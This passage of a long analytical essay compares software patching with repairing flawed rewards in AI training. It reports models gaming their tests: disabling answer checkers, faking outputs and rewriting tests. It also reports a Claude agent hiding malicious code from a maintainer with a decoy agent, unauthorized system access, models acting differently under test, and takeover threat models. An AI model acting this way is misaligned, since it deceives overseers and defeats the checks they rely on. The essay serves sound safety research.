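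| Zhong and colleagues | Terminal Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Terminal Bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 7.8% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 12.1% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Terminal Bench | Claude Opus 5, able to read the checking program | 99.3% | 63.1% |

Repair worked best on KernelBench, probably because the tasks in the subset used share one checking program. A fix found on one task could protect all the others, and the final version combined fixes from 13 tasks. Terminal Bench tasks differ more, so fewer fixes carry over.

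New exploits kept appearing in both studies. On KernelBench, the hacker was still finding them when the run ended after 14 rounds, although the stronger models' attacks had stopped working by the eighth. In one task studied by Zeng and colleagues, the hacker disabled a function that compared the agent's answers with the correct ones. The fixer wrote a replacement, and the hacker overwrote that too. In later attacks, the hacker made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. Claude Opus 5 failed to exploit the final version in all three attempts, but succeeded in all three on a version the fixer had repaired only once, using a batch of attacks collected beforehand.

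Later rounds of repair had less effect than earlier ones. When Claude Opus 5 could read the checking program, its success rate was 96.1% after the move to a separate environment, 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen.

Repairs can also block honest work. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs with a fixed reference solution instead of a solver agent. The final checking program rejected every honest attempt by the two stronger models until the researchers had the fixer relax it. On Terminal Bench, where they used a solver agent, the share of honest attempts that passed still fell from 76% to 65%. With more safeguards, Zeng and colleagues kept Claude Opus 5's honest success rate at 91.2%, close to the original 93.1%. Without them, it fell to 71.2%.

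*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) shows that developers could easily mistake a failed repair for a good one. A language model wrote new tests to block known exploits, but 61.9% of those tests rejected the correct solution. An AI judge declared seven tasks repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was.

Human repair also leaves some flaws in place. Rajan notes that the maintainers of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version and hacked 23 of them in a single round. Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the checking program. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to erase a file securely, but from inside the test environment, secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion.

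### Repair while the model is training

In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) repaired environments while a model was learning to exploit them. They trained a small language model for 160 steps on 256 coding tasks with eight kinds of built-in flaws. The model had already seen 3,000 examples of hacking, so it did not have to discover the idea of hacking by itself.

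When a passing solution triggered the detector, a larger model proposed a repair. The repair took effect only if it left the task unchanged, blocked the exploit and still accepted known good solutions. The detector raised 448 false alarms in two of the runs, and these checks rejected every resulting repair. The researchers also copied successful repairs to similar tasks, so 11 original repairs secured all 256 tasks in the main run.

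| When repairs took effect | Hacking during training | Hacking afterwards on separate, unrepaired tasks | Separate tasks solved honestly at least once in eight tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.9% | 83.0% | 21.7% |
| At the next step | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |
| After a further 20 steps | 0.21% | 0.3% | 45.0% |
| After a further 50 steps | 0.38% | 0.2% | 39.2% |
| Only after the model had learned to hack | 1.4% | 85.7% | 25.8% |

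Delaying repair by 20 or 50 steps barely increased hacking because, without repair, hacking became common only around step 72. Starting repair after the model had learned to hack was much worse. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model still hacked most of the separate tasks, whose flaws remained open. It had apparently stopped using the closed exploits but kept its habit of looking for others. This agrees with Gui's explanation of why models search for leaked answers even where none exist.

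Waiting for the model to reveal flaws had an advantage over trying to repair them all beforehand. When Lu and colleagues searched for flaws only before training and repaired each task separately, they fixed 9 of the 256 tasks, and hacking was as common as with no repair.

The model also found exploits that the main detector missed. On 32 other tasks, the researchers had closed the built-in routes but left only two or three test cases per task. One task's public examples covered the inputs 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The model returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15. Adding tests during training reduced hacking on these tasks from 22.3% to 2.1%.

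The results may not carry over to the most capable models. The researchers chose the flaws in the main experiment, and the repair model was eight times as large as the model in training. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger one to make the repairs.

How developers respond to hacking matters as well as how fast, because penalizing its visible signs can teach a model to hide hacking instead of stopping. A drop in hacking can also be temporary, so developers who stop monitoring after one can miss its return. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models had permission to rewrite their own tests. Most early attempts failed because the models' own code could not pass the new tests, so the models turned to honest solutions. After about 25 steps, they went back to rewriting the tests with a method that worked.

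### When hacking spreads to other behavior

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models that learned to hack rewards in coding environments resembling those used to train its products. The hacking led to other misbehavior outside those environments, so a reward flaw can do harm beyond the task that contains it. Lu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models carry deceptive habits over to later tasks.

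*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested the effect again and compared two remedies. Misalignment on a set of behavioral tests rose clearly around the time a model began to hack, but not in runs where the model never learned to hack. The first remedy, inoculation prompting, uses training instructions that present hacking as acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way learned to hack but behaved about as well on the behavioral tests as models that had never hacked. The second remedy was to train a model beforehand on documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model adopted that belief and defended it in debate, but the misbehavior still spread.

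Inoculation prompting limits the damage from a flaw that developers have not yet found. It does not repair the flaw, and the model still learns to hack.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a related experiment with a deliberately misaligned model. In simulations, the model was more willing than Anthropic's released models to attack infrastructure and get around safety controls, yet it could look largely normal on broad safety tests. Anthropic said it had not confirmed that reward hacking was a cause of the real incidents.

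In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misbehavior.

### Hacking rates for successive models

Developers publish some hacking rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that have no honest solution:

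| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, with an instruction not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer's screen and controls | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| The same, with an instruction not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in all four comparisons, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The coding rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per rate. If so, the drop from 45.0% to 37.5% is a difference of only three attempts.

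Hacking rates from different tests do not form a trend. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 30.4% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5's rate differed greatly between two sets of coding tasks, so the choice of tasks can matter more than the model. *Claude Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) reported "record cheating" by a newer Claude model on 200 security-repair tasks, two months after Mythos Preview had appeared to improve.

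Models may also hack less by default while getting better at it when asked. Rajan prompted two Claude models in the same way to attack 49 coding tasks. The older Sonnet 4 found an exploit in 22.4% of them and the newer Sonnet 5.5 in 57.8%. Training can reinforce an exploit only after the model has produced it, so both its inclination and its ability to hack matter.

Counts of hackable tasks differ even for the same benchmark. Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. both report 3,632 successful hacks by the same three models, but Zhong et al. count 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 as hackable, while Zeng et al. count 47. The difference may come from how they assigned tasks that appear in more than one benchmark.

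The published rates are therefore evidence that reward hacking fell between two Claude models on particular tests, but not that it is declining in general. To establish a general decline, evaluators would have to test each new model on the same tasks, with the same instructions and scoring, and keep those tasks out of its training data.

### The missing repair times

No public data series shows how long developers take to detect and repair a reward exploit after training first rewards it. Reward proxies have no equivalent, even a flawed one, of the software figures for time to exploit and time to fix.

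Researchers have better data on when hacking begins. *SimHack* (2026) provides step-by-step records of 325 training runs on coding tasks. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the start of hacking as the first step at which the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the use of shortcuts, both pass set thresholds. The start varied widely with the kind of flaw.

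Developers may also have time to act on early signs of hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a warning measure passed its threshold around step 124 on average, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. If a training step takes ten minutes, developers would have less than seven hours to respond. Lu and colleagues also counted the delays in their experiment in steps, and they chose the delays themselves, so the experiment does not show how quickly a real team responds.

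A useful record would list four dates for each flaw: when training first rewarded the exploit, when developers noticed it, when they changed the reward, and when the retrained model stopped hacking on tasks it had not seen. It would also include known flaws that remain unrepaired. To find the first date, developers would need to search old training logs, because the first exploit they notice may not be the first that training rewarded. Bilge and Dumitras did much the same when they searched old download records for the start of zero-day attacks.

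## Where the software race fails as a model of proxy repair

The software record is evidence about proxy repair only if the same causes operate in AI training. Some of them do not, and AI developers have advantages that most software makers lack.

### Flaws exploited during training and after release

During training, the developer controls the tasks, the checking program and the model. The closest software case is a company that fuzzes its own program before release and fixes the flaws it finds before they harm customers. But a fuzzing tool does not change when it finds a flaw, whereas training changes the model that the developer later releases. The harm can therefore continue after the flaw is fixed.

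After release, a model may exploit flaws in whatever checks its work, such as a customer's tests or a monitoring program. If the developer does not know about the flaw, the case resembles a zero-day, and the damage depends mostly on how long it takes someone to notice. Once the developer knows, it can replace a model it hosts for everyone, like the owner of a web service. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, its position is closer to that of the PHP project, because other people can keep running old copies.

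### Why training leaves fewer flaws alone

Attackers exploit only a small share of published software flaws, partly because they lack time or expect no profit. Neither limit protects a reward proxy, because training reinforces any behavior that earns reward.

Suppose a model tries a particular exploit with probability p on each attempt, and training includes n attempts. The chance that training finds the exploit at least once is

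1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the model tries an exploit once in 10,000 attempts on average, a run of 100,000 attempts is almost certain to include it (99.995%). The chance falls to 1% if the model tries it once in ten million attempts.

Even an exploit found during training may not spread. Many training methods reinforce an attempt according to how far its reward exceeds the average for that task. If one of eight attempts passes by hacking and the other seven fail, the hack's reward of 1 is well above the average of 1/8, so training reinforces it. If all eight pass and only one is a hack, the hack's reward equals the average, so training does not reinforce it. Flaws therefore matter most on tasks the model cannot yet do honestly. This fits Gui's finding that models rarely searched for leaked answers on easy problems.

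Like attackers on software, a model in training leaves many flaws unexploited at any one level of ability, which supports the software comparison. But a more capable model may try exploits that an earlier one never produced. Frequent exploitation also helps repair by showing developers where the flaws are, as in the experiment by Lu and colleagues.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that an AI system will respond to each patch by finding something similar that the patch does not cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it becomes capable enough to plan to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty for that. As they extend the penalty to cover each new plan, the AI turns to cocaine,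 then to inventing a drug that is not on the banned list, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to advertising heroin. It goes back to taking out the garbage, and all seems well until it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains to produce opiates on their own.

The penalties fail because they leave the goal unchanged. If heroin scores 90 on the AI's measure of happiness and cocaine scores 88, a penalty of 100 on heroin makes cocaine the highest-scoring option.

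Yudkowsky expects this pattern when three conditions hold. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that blocking one option leads it to a similar one. The setting must offer too many similar options for anyone to list, unlike tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can check every square. Finally, nobody can specify exactly which outcomes are good, unlike in chess, where the rules define a win and programmers don't need to ban bad moves one by one.

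Software follows much the same pattern, since attackers often reach a patched flaw by another route. The hacker agent in Zeng and colleagues' experiments also worked around its opponent's repairs.

The main difference is in the third condition. A web server has a clear rule that outsiders must not run code on it. A variant of a flaw breaks the same rule, so anyone who sees it work knows that it is also a flaw. The programmers in Yudkowsky's story have no such rule, so each patch needs a new judgment about what people value. For example, when they try to ban giving people drugs against their will, they have to word the ban so that it doesn't close the better parts of psychiatric hospitals.

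Yudkowsky's conditions also suggest that proxy repair should work best where tasks vary little. It worked better on KernelBench, whose tasks share one checking program, than on the more varied Terminal Bench, though two benchmarks are not much evidence.

Yudkowsky proposed limiting an AI to approved kinds of action instead of banning bad ones. Memory-safe languages similarly rule out a whole class of software flaws. Zeng and colleagues tried a version of this approach by moving the checking program where the agent could not edit it. But the move alone hardly reduced cheating by Claude Opus 5 when the model could read the program, because it could cheat in other ways.

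A commenter on the article, evidently the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky addresses him as Paul), agreed that a fixed goal with ad hoc penalties looked "totally doomed". He doubted that sensible developers would build such a system. Yet Baldo and colleagues added penalties to a reward model one pattern at a time, and the results improved over a short run. Such penalties can evidently help for some time, and Christiano's own account of failure also begins with a period in which they help.

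### When people can no longer judge the patch

Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, begins his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A system can learn to persuade someone by trial and error, because it can observe whether the person agrees, but it can't learn this way to help someone find out what is true. Similarly, the police can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it.

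Christiano expects people to notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions, which he expects to work "for a while". As the systems grow more complex, repair becomes "too challenging for human reasoning to solve directly". People then have to improve their repairs by trial and error as well, which requires a measure of whether a repair worked. That measure is another flawed proxy. Eventually, the systems that do well under the flawed proxies work against large attempts to fix the proxies.

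Yudkowsky's argument implies that a new exploit will follow each patch, while Christiano's implies that people will lose the ability to tell whether a patch worked. The history of software security provides a lot of evidence about the first problem but very little about the second, because a working attack proves that a fix has failed, as happened with the first Log4j fix.

Proxy repair already has mild cases of the second problem. In Rajan's audit, for example, an AI judge approved failed repairs. Rajan could expose the mistake by running the tests, but Christiano is concerned with work for which nobody has such a test.

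Software security also involves judgment. Maintainers and Claude, for example, often disagreed about how severe a flaw was, but people could still check whether each attack worked. Developers can often check coding rewards in a similar way, using hidden tests. Progress has been slower outside such work. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his team had made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", despite focusing much of its 2025 research on supervising them.

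### When the exploiter is more capable than the checker

Software attackers and defenders are mostly people of similar ability with similar tools. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that suppressing unwanted behavior requires understanding more than the system being suppressed, and that people may lose this advantage over AI. At a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026, the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton compared the task to asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) also reports his remark that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

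Christiano, who gave the lectures, described a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge and encountered a human maintainer. It hid what it had done and created a second agent to pose as a user of the product and support its request. The exploit worked on the person doing the checking. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano also said that AI systems can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to suit the evaluator. A repair can therefore seem to work in the test but fail elsewhere.

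Some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's test machine, a partial parallel to an AI model that behaves well when it detects a test. Defenders respond by making test machines look real. AI developers can also make their tests realistic, though this becomes harder as models get better at telling tests from real use.

The checkers can also use AI. Repairs that Zeng and colleagues made with weaker models blocked most of Claude Opus 5's cheating when Opus 5 could not read the checking program. A less capable repairer can therefore remove much of the danger, at least when the gap in ability is as small as in that study. It is unknown whether this would hold for a model far beyond human ability. Reed interviewed a researcher who expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence. If that is right, results from smaller gaps may be a poor guide to larger ones.

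### What a model keeps after the repair

A software patch does not necessarily remove an intruder who got in earlier, so CISA requires federal agencies to look for signs of a break-in when they patch the most dangerous flaws. Training has a similar problem. The model that Lu and colleagues corrected late kept hacking the tasks they had not repaired.

A server's owner can erase the machine and reinstall clean software, while an AI developer who wants to return to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in training, needs to know when the unwanted behavior began. This is difficult to determine if the model has learned something broader than a few exploits.

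Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for such a broader tendency. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader, the process that scores its work, will reward. A reward-seeking model and one that shares the developer's aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers needed a way to tell them apart.

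Researchers took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two versions of each on invented documents. For one version, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. For the other, the documents reversed the two preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to their supervisor and finishing the work.

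| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later o3 checkpoint's behavior depended far more on the grader's perceived preference. This dependence also increased on average across 14 coding tests, though the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, teaching an open-weight model to hack rewards raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so their results do not show how the released model behaves.

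Reward-seeking could make correction less effective without any visible sign. If developers penalize an exploit, the model may learn only that this grader now penalizes it. The model would then stop using that exploit but remain just as willing to use the next flaw. A patched program does not react to its patch in this way. The nearest software equivalent is the attacker, who also keeps the same aim after a patch, but the attacker is separate from the product, whereas a reward-seeking model is the product being sold.

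### Harms that end the repairs

The race between exploiting and patching software can continue for decades because the victims of attacks usually recover. WannaCry disrupted dozens of English hospital trusts, and they went on treating patients and installing patches. Some damage from break-ins is permanent, since nobody can take back stolen records, but it seldom prevents later repairs.

If a failure could end people's ability to make repairs, the average outcome would be the wrong thing to measure. Suppose each round of repair has a 1% chance of failing badly. Over 100 rounds, one would expect one bad failure. If defenders can recover from it, they bear its cost and continue. If they can't, the chance of getting through all 100 rounds is only

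0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

Christiano has long considered this kind of failure possible. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he described a world that had delegated most of its work to a huge number of AI systems. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the systems could stop anyone who tried to reverse the change.

His warnings have since become more urgent. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk for the next year alone was closer to 10% than to 1%. In Patel's summary of his view, fixing reward hacks and building better graders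 will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

This gives a rough date for the "for a while" of 2019. The percentages are one expert's judgment, and the software record cannot confirm or refute them.

Rohin Shah, who leads work on AI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, thinks such an outcome is plausible but unlikely. In a December 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Shah said that developers might train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, but not a year. A model that learns to cheat on such tasks should by default pursue a high score at the end of the week or month, whereas taking over the world would serve a much longer-term goal. Shah accepts that short-term cheating could develop into such a goal, but has seen no convincing argument that it usually will.

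Shah has also argued, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in smaller ways before they can fail catastrophically, and people will learn from those failures. Software is encouraging here, since projects such as PHP changed their practices after a scare. But *What failure looks like* argues that if developers are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them of the large one.

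### Advantages that software makers lack

An AI developer can pause training, change the reward, return to an earlier checkpoint and train again without asking anyone else to install anything. The later the developer notices a problem, the more training is lost by going back. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, hacking became common around step 72 of 160 when nobody repaired the tasks. A developer who noticed only at the end and returned to step 72 would lose 88 steps, or 55% of the run.

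Competition can also make a developer unwilling to pause. Christiano told Patel that slowing down would be costly and painful, partly because AI companies' security is too weak. While a company delayed a powerful model for safety reasons, someone could steal the model or the methods for building it.

Training also leaves better records than software attacks do. Bilge and Dumitras had to search old antivirus data for traces of zero-day attacks, but an AI developer can log every attempt a model makes and search the logs again whenever a better detector exists. The logs are far too long for people to read in full. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Claude was doing most of this reading at Anthropic by early 2026.

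Logs do not always show why a model acted as it did. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39–42% of transcripts but reasoned openly about it in only 30–32%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, they acted this way without openly reasoning about it. A reader commenting on Leike's post warned that if closely related models both do the research and check it, they may share the same blind spots, and nobody independent will catch the errors.

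A model in training cannot buy exploits on a market, and it normally gains nothing by saving one for later, whereas the private group that RAND studied could keep flaws secret for years. A model with long-term aims would be an exception. Shah told 80,000 Hours that a model might avoid doing anything suspicious until it had the power to succeed, and that safety methods must withstand this strategy. Such a model would resemble an attacker saving a zero-day, and its training logs might contain nothing suspicious.

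Finally, developers can keep their repairs private, whereas a software patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Secrecy helps less during training, because a blocked exploit stops earning reward and training then reinforces whatever still works, even if the repair is secret. It is more useful for safeguards that a model will face after training. Shah said that researchers used to favor adding AI safety papers to the training data so that models could help with the research, but that many would now rather remove them, partly because a misaligned model could use a detailed description of the safeguards to evade them.

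Outsiders cannot check private repairs, and other developers cannot copy them. Shah supports giving independent evaluators enough access to examine what companies do, which would reduce the first problem.

### The case for continual correction

Leike makes the best-documented case that developers can keep correcting their models. *Alignment is not solved* begins with the failures of early 2025. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often hacked its tests, and o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived people at record rates, though Anthropic corrected most of this behavior before release. Leike was worried enough about the trend to write an internal memo.

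The trend then reversed. Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude improved from May to September 2025 and again by November, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Simple corrections greatly reduced harmful behavior by agents. Anthropic added some training examples and prompts targeting this behavior, and from Sonnet 4.5 onward it fell to almost zero in the company's tests.

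One of Leike's examples is some evidence against the worry that models behave well only when they recognize a test. Anthropic found a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested, and removed it. The model then behaved better, whereas it should have behaved worse if test awareness had been the main reason for its good results.

Leike acknowledges that people can still read and understand what these models do, and that supervising superhuman models remains unsolved. But he thinks developers don't have to solve that problem themselves. They need to build an AI they can trust that is as good as people at alignment research, and it can work out how to align its successors. Since it would be no more capable than its supervisors, they could check its work.

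The plan depends on people correcting models until that handover and then judging whether the AI's research is sound. Leike calls alignment research a hard fuzzy task, a kind his team had made little progress on. He suggests ways around this, such as scoring the parts of the research that people can measure and having models replicate important findings many times. Christiano's objection applies to the scores, which are also proxies, and replication will not remove an error that all the models share.

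In January 2026, Leike described progress during 2025. Anthropic has since reported that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Both findings can be true, since developers can make progress while each further improvement takes more work, but Anthropic's is a reason not to assume the 2025 trend will continue.

Even some who think well of current models put limited weight on that trend. Shah told 80,000 Hours that success with today's systems is not much evidence about systems that people cannot easily oversee. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considered most current models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub 2025). Shah is optimistic more because he expects many of the underlying problems to appear early enough to work on. He accepts that the solutions must still hold when AI systems first become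 powerful enough to take over, when developers may get only one attempt.

The table shows how each feature makes proxy repair harder or easier than software repair. The evidence is strong if experiments or company practice show the feature directly, moderate if they show it only for small models or under special conditions, and weak if it is mainly argument.

| Feature | During training | After release | Evidence |
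|---|---|---|---|
| Training pursues whatever earns reward | Harder, though flaws also show up sooner | Harder if the habit persists | Moderate |
| Recognizing a flaw may take judgment | Harder, except where tests can settle the matter | Harder | Moderate |
| Changing the reward does not undo learning | Harder | Harder | Moderate |
| The exploiter may outmatch its checkers | Harder as models improve | Harder as models improve | Weak for large gaps in ability |
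| Some harms may be irreversible | Little difference for most hacks | Much harder if a takeover is possible | Weak |
| One developer can pause, roll back and retrain | Easier | Easier for hosted models only | Strong |
| Developers can log every episode | Easier | Somewhat easier where the developer can monitor use | Strong for recording, moderate for detection |
| No outside market or stockpile of exploits | Easier | Uncertain, since a model could wait | Weak |
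| Repairs can stay private | Slightly easier | Easier | Weak |
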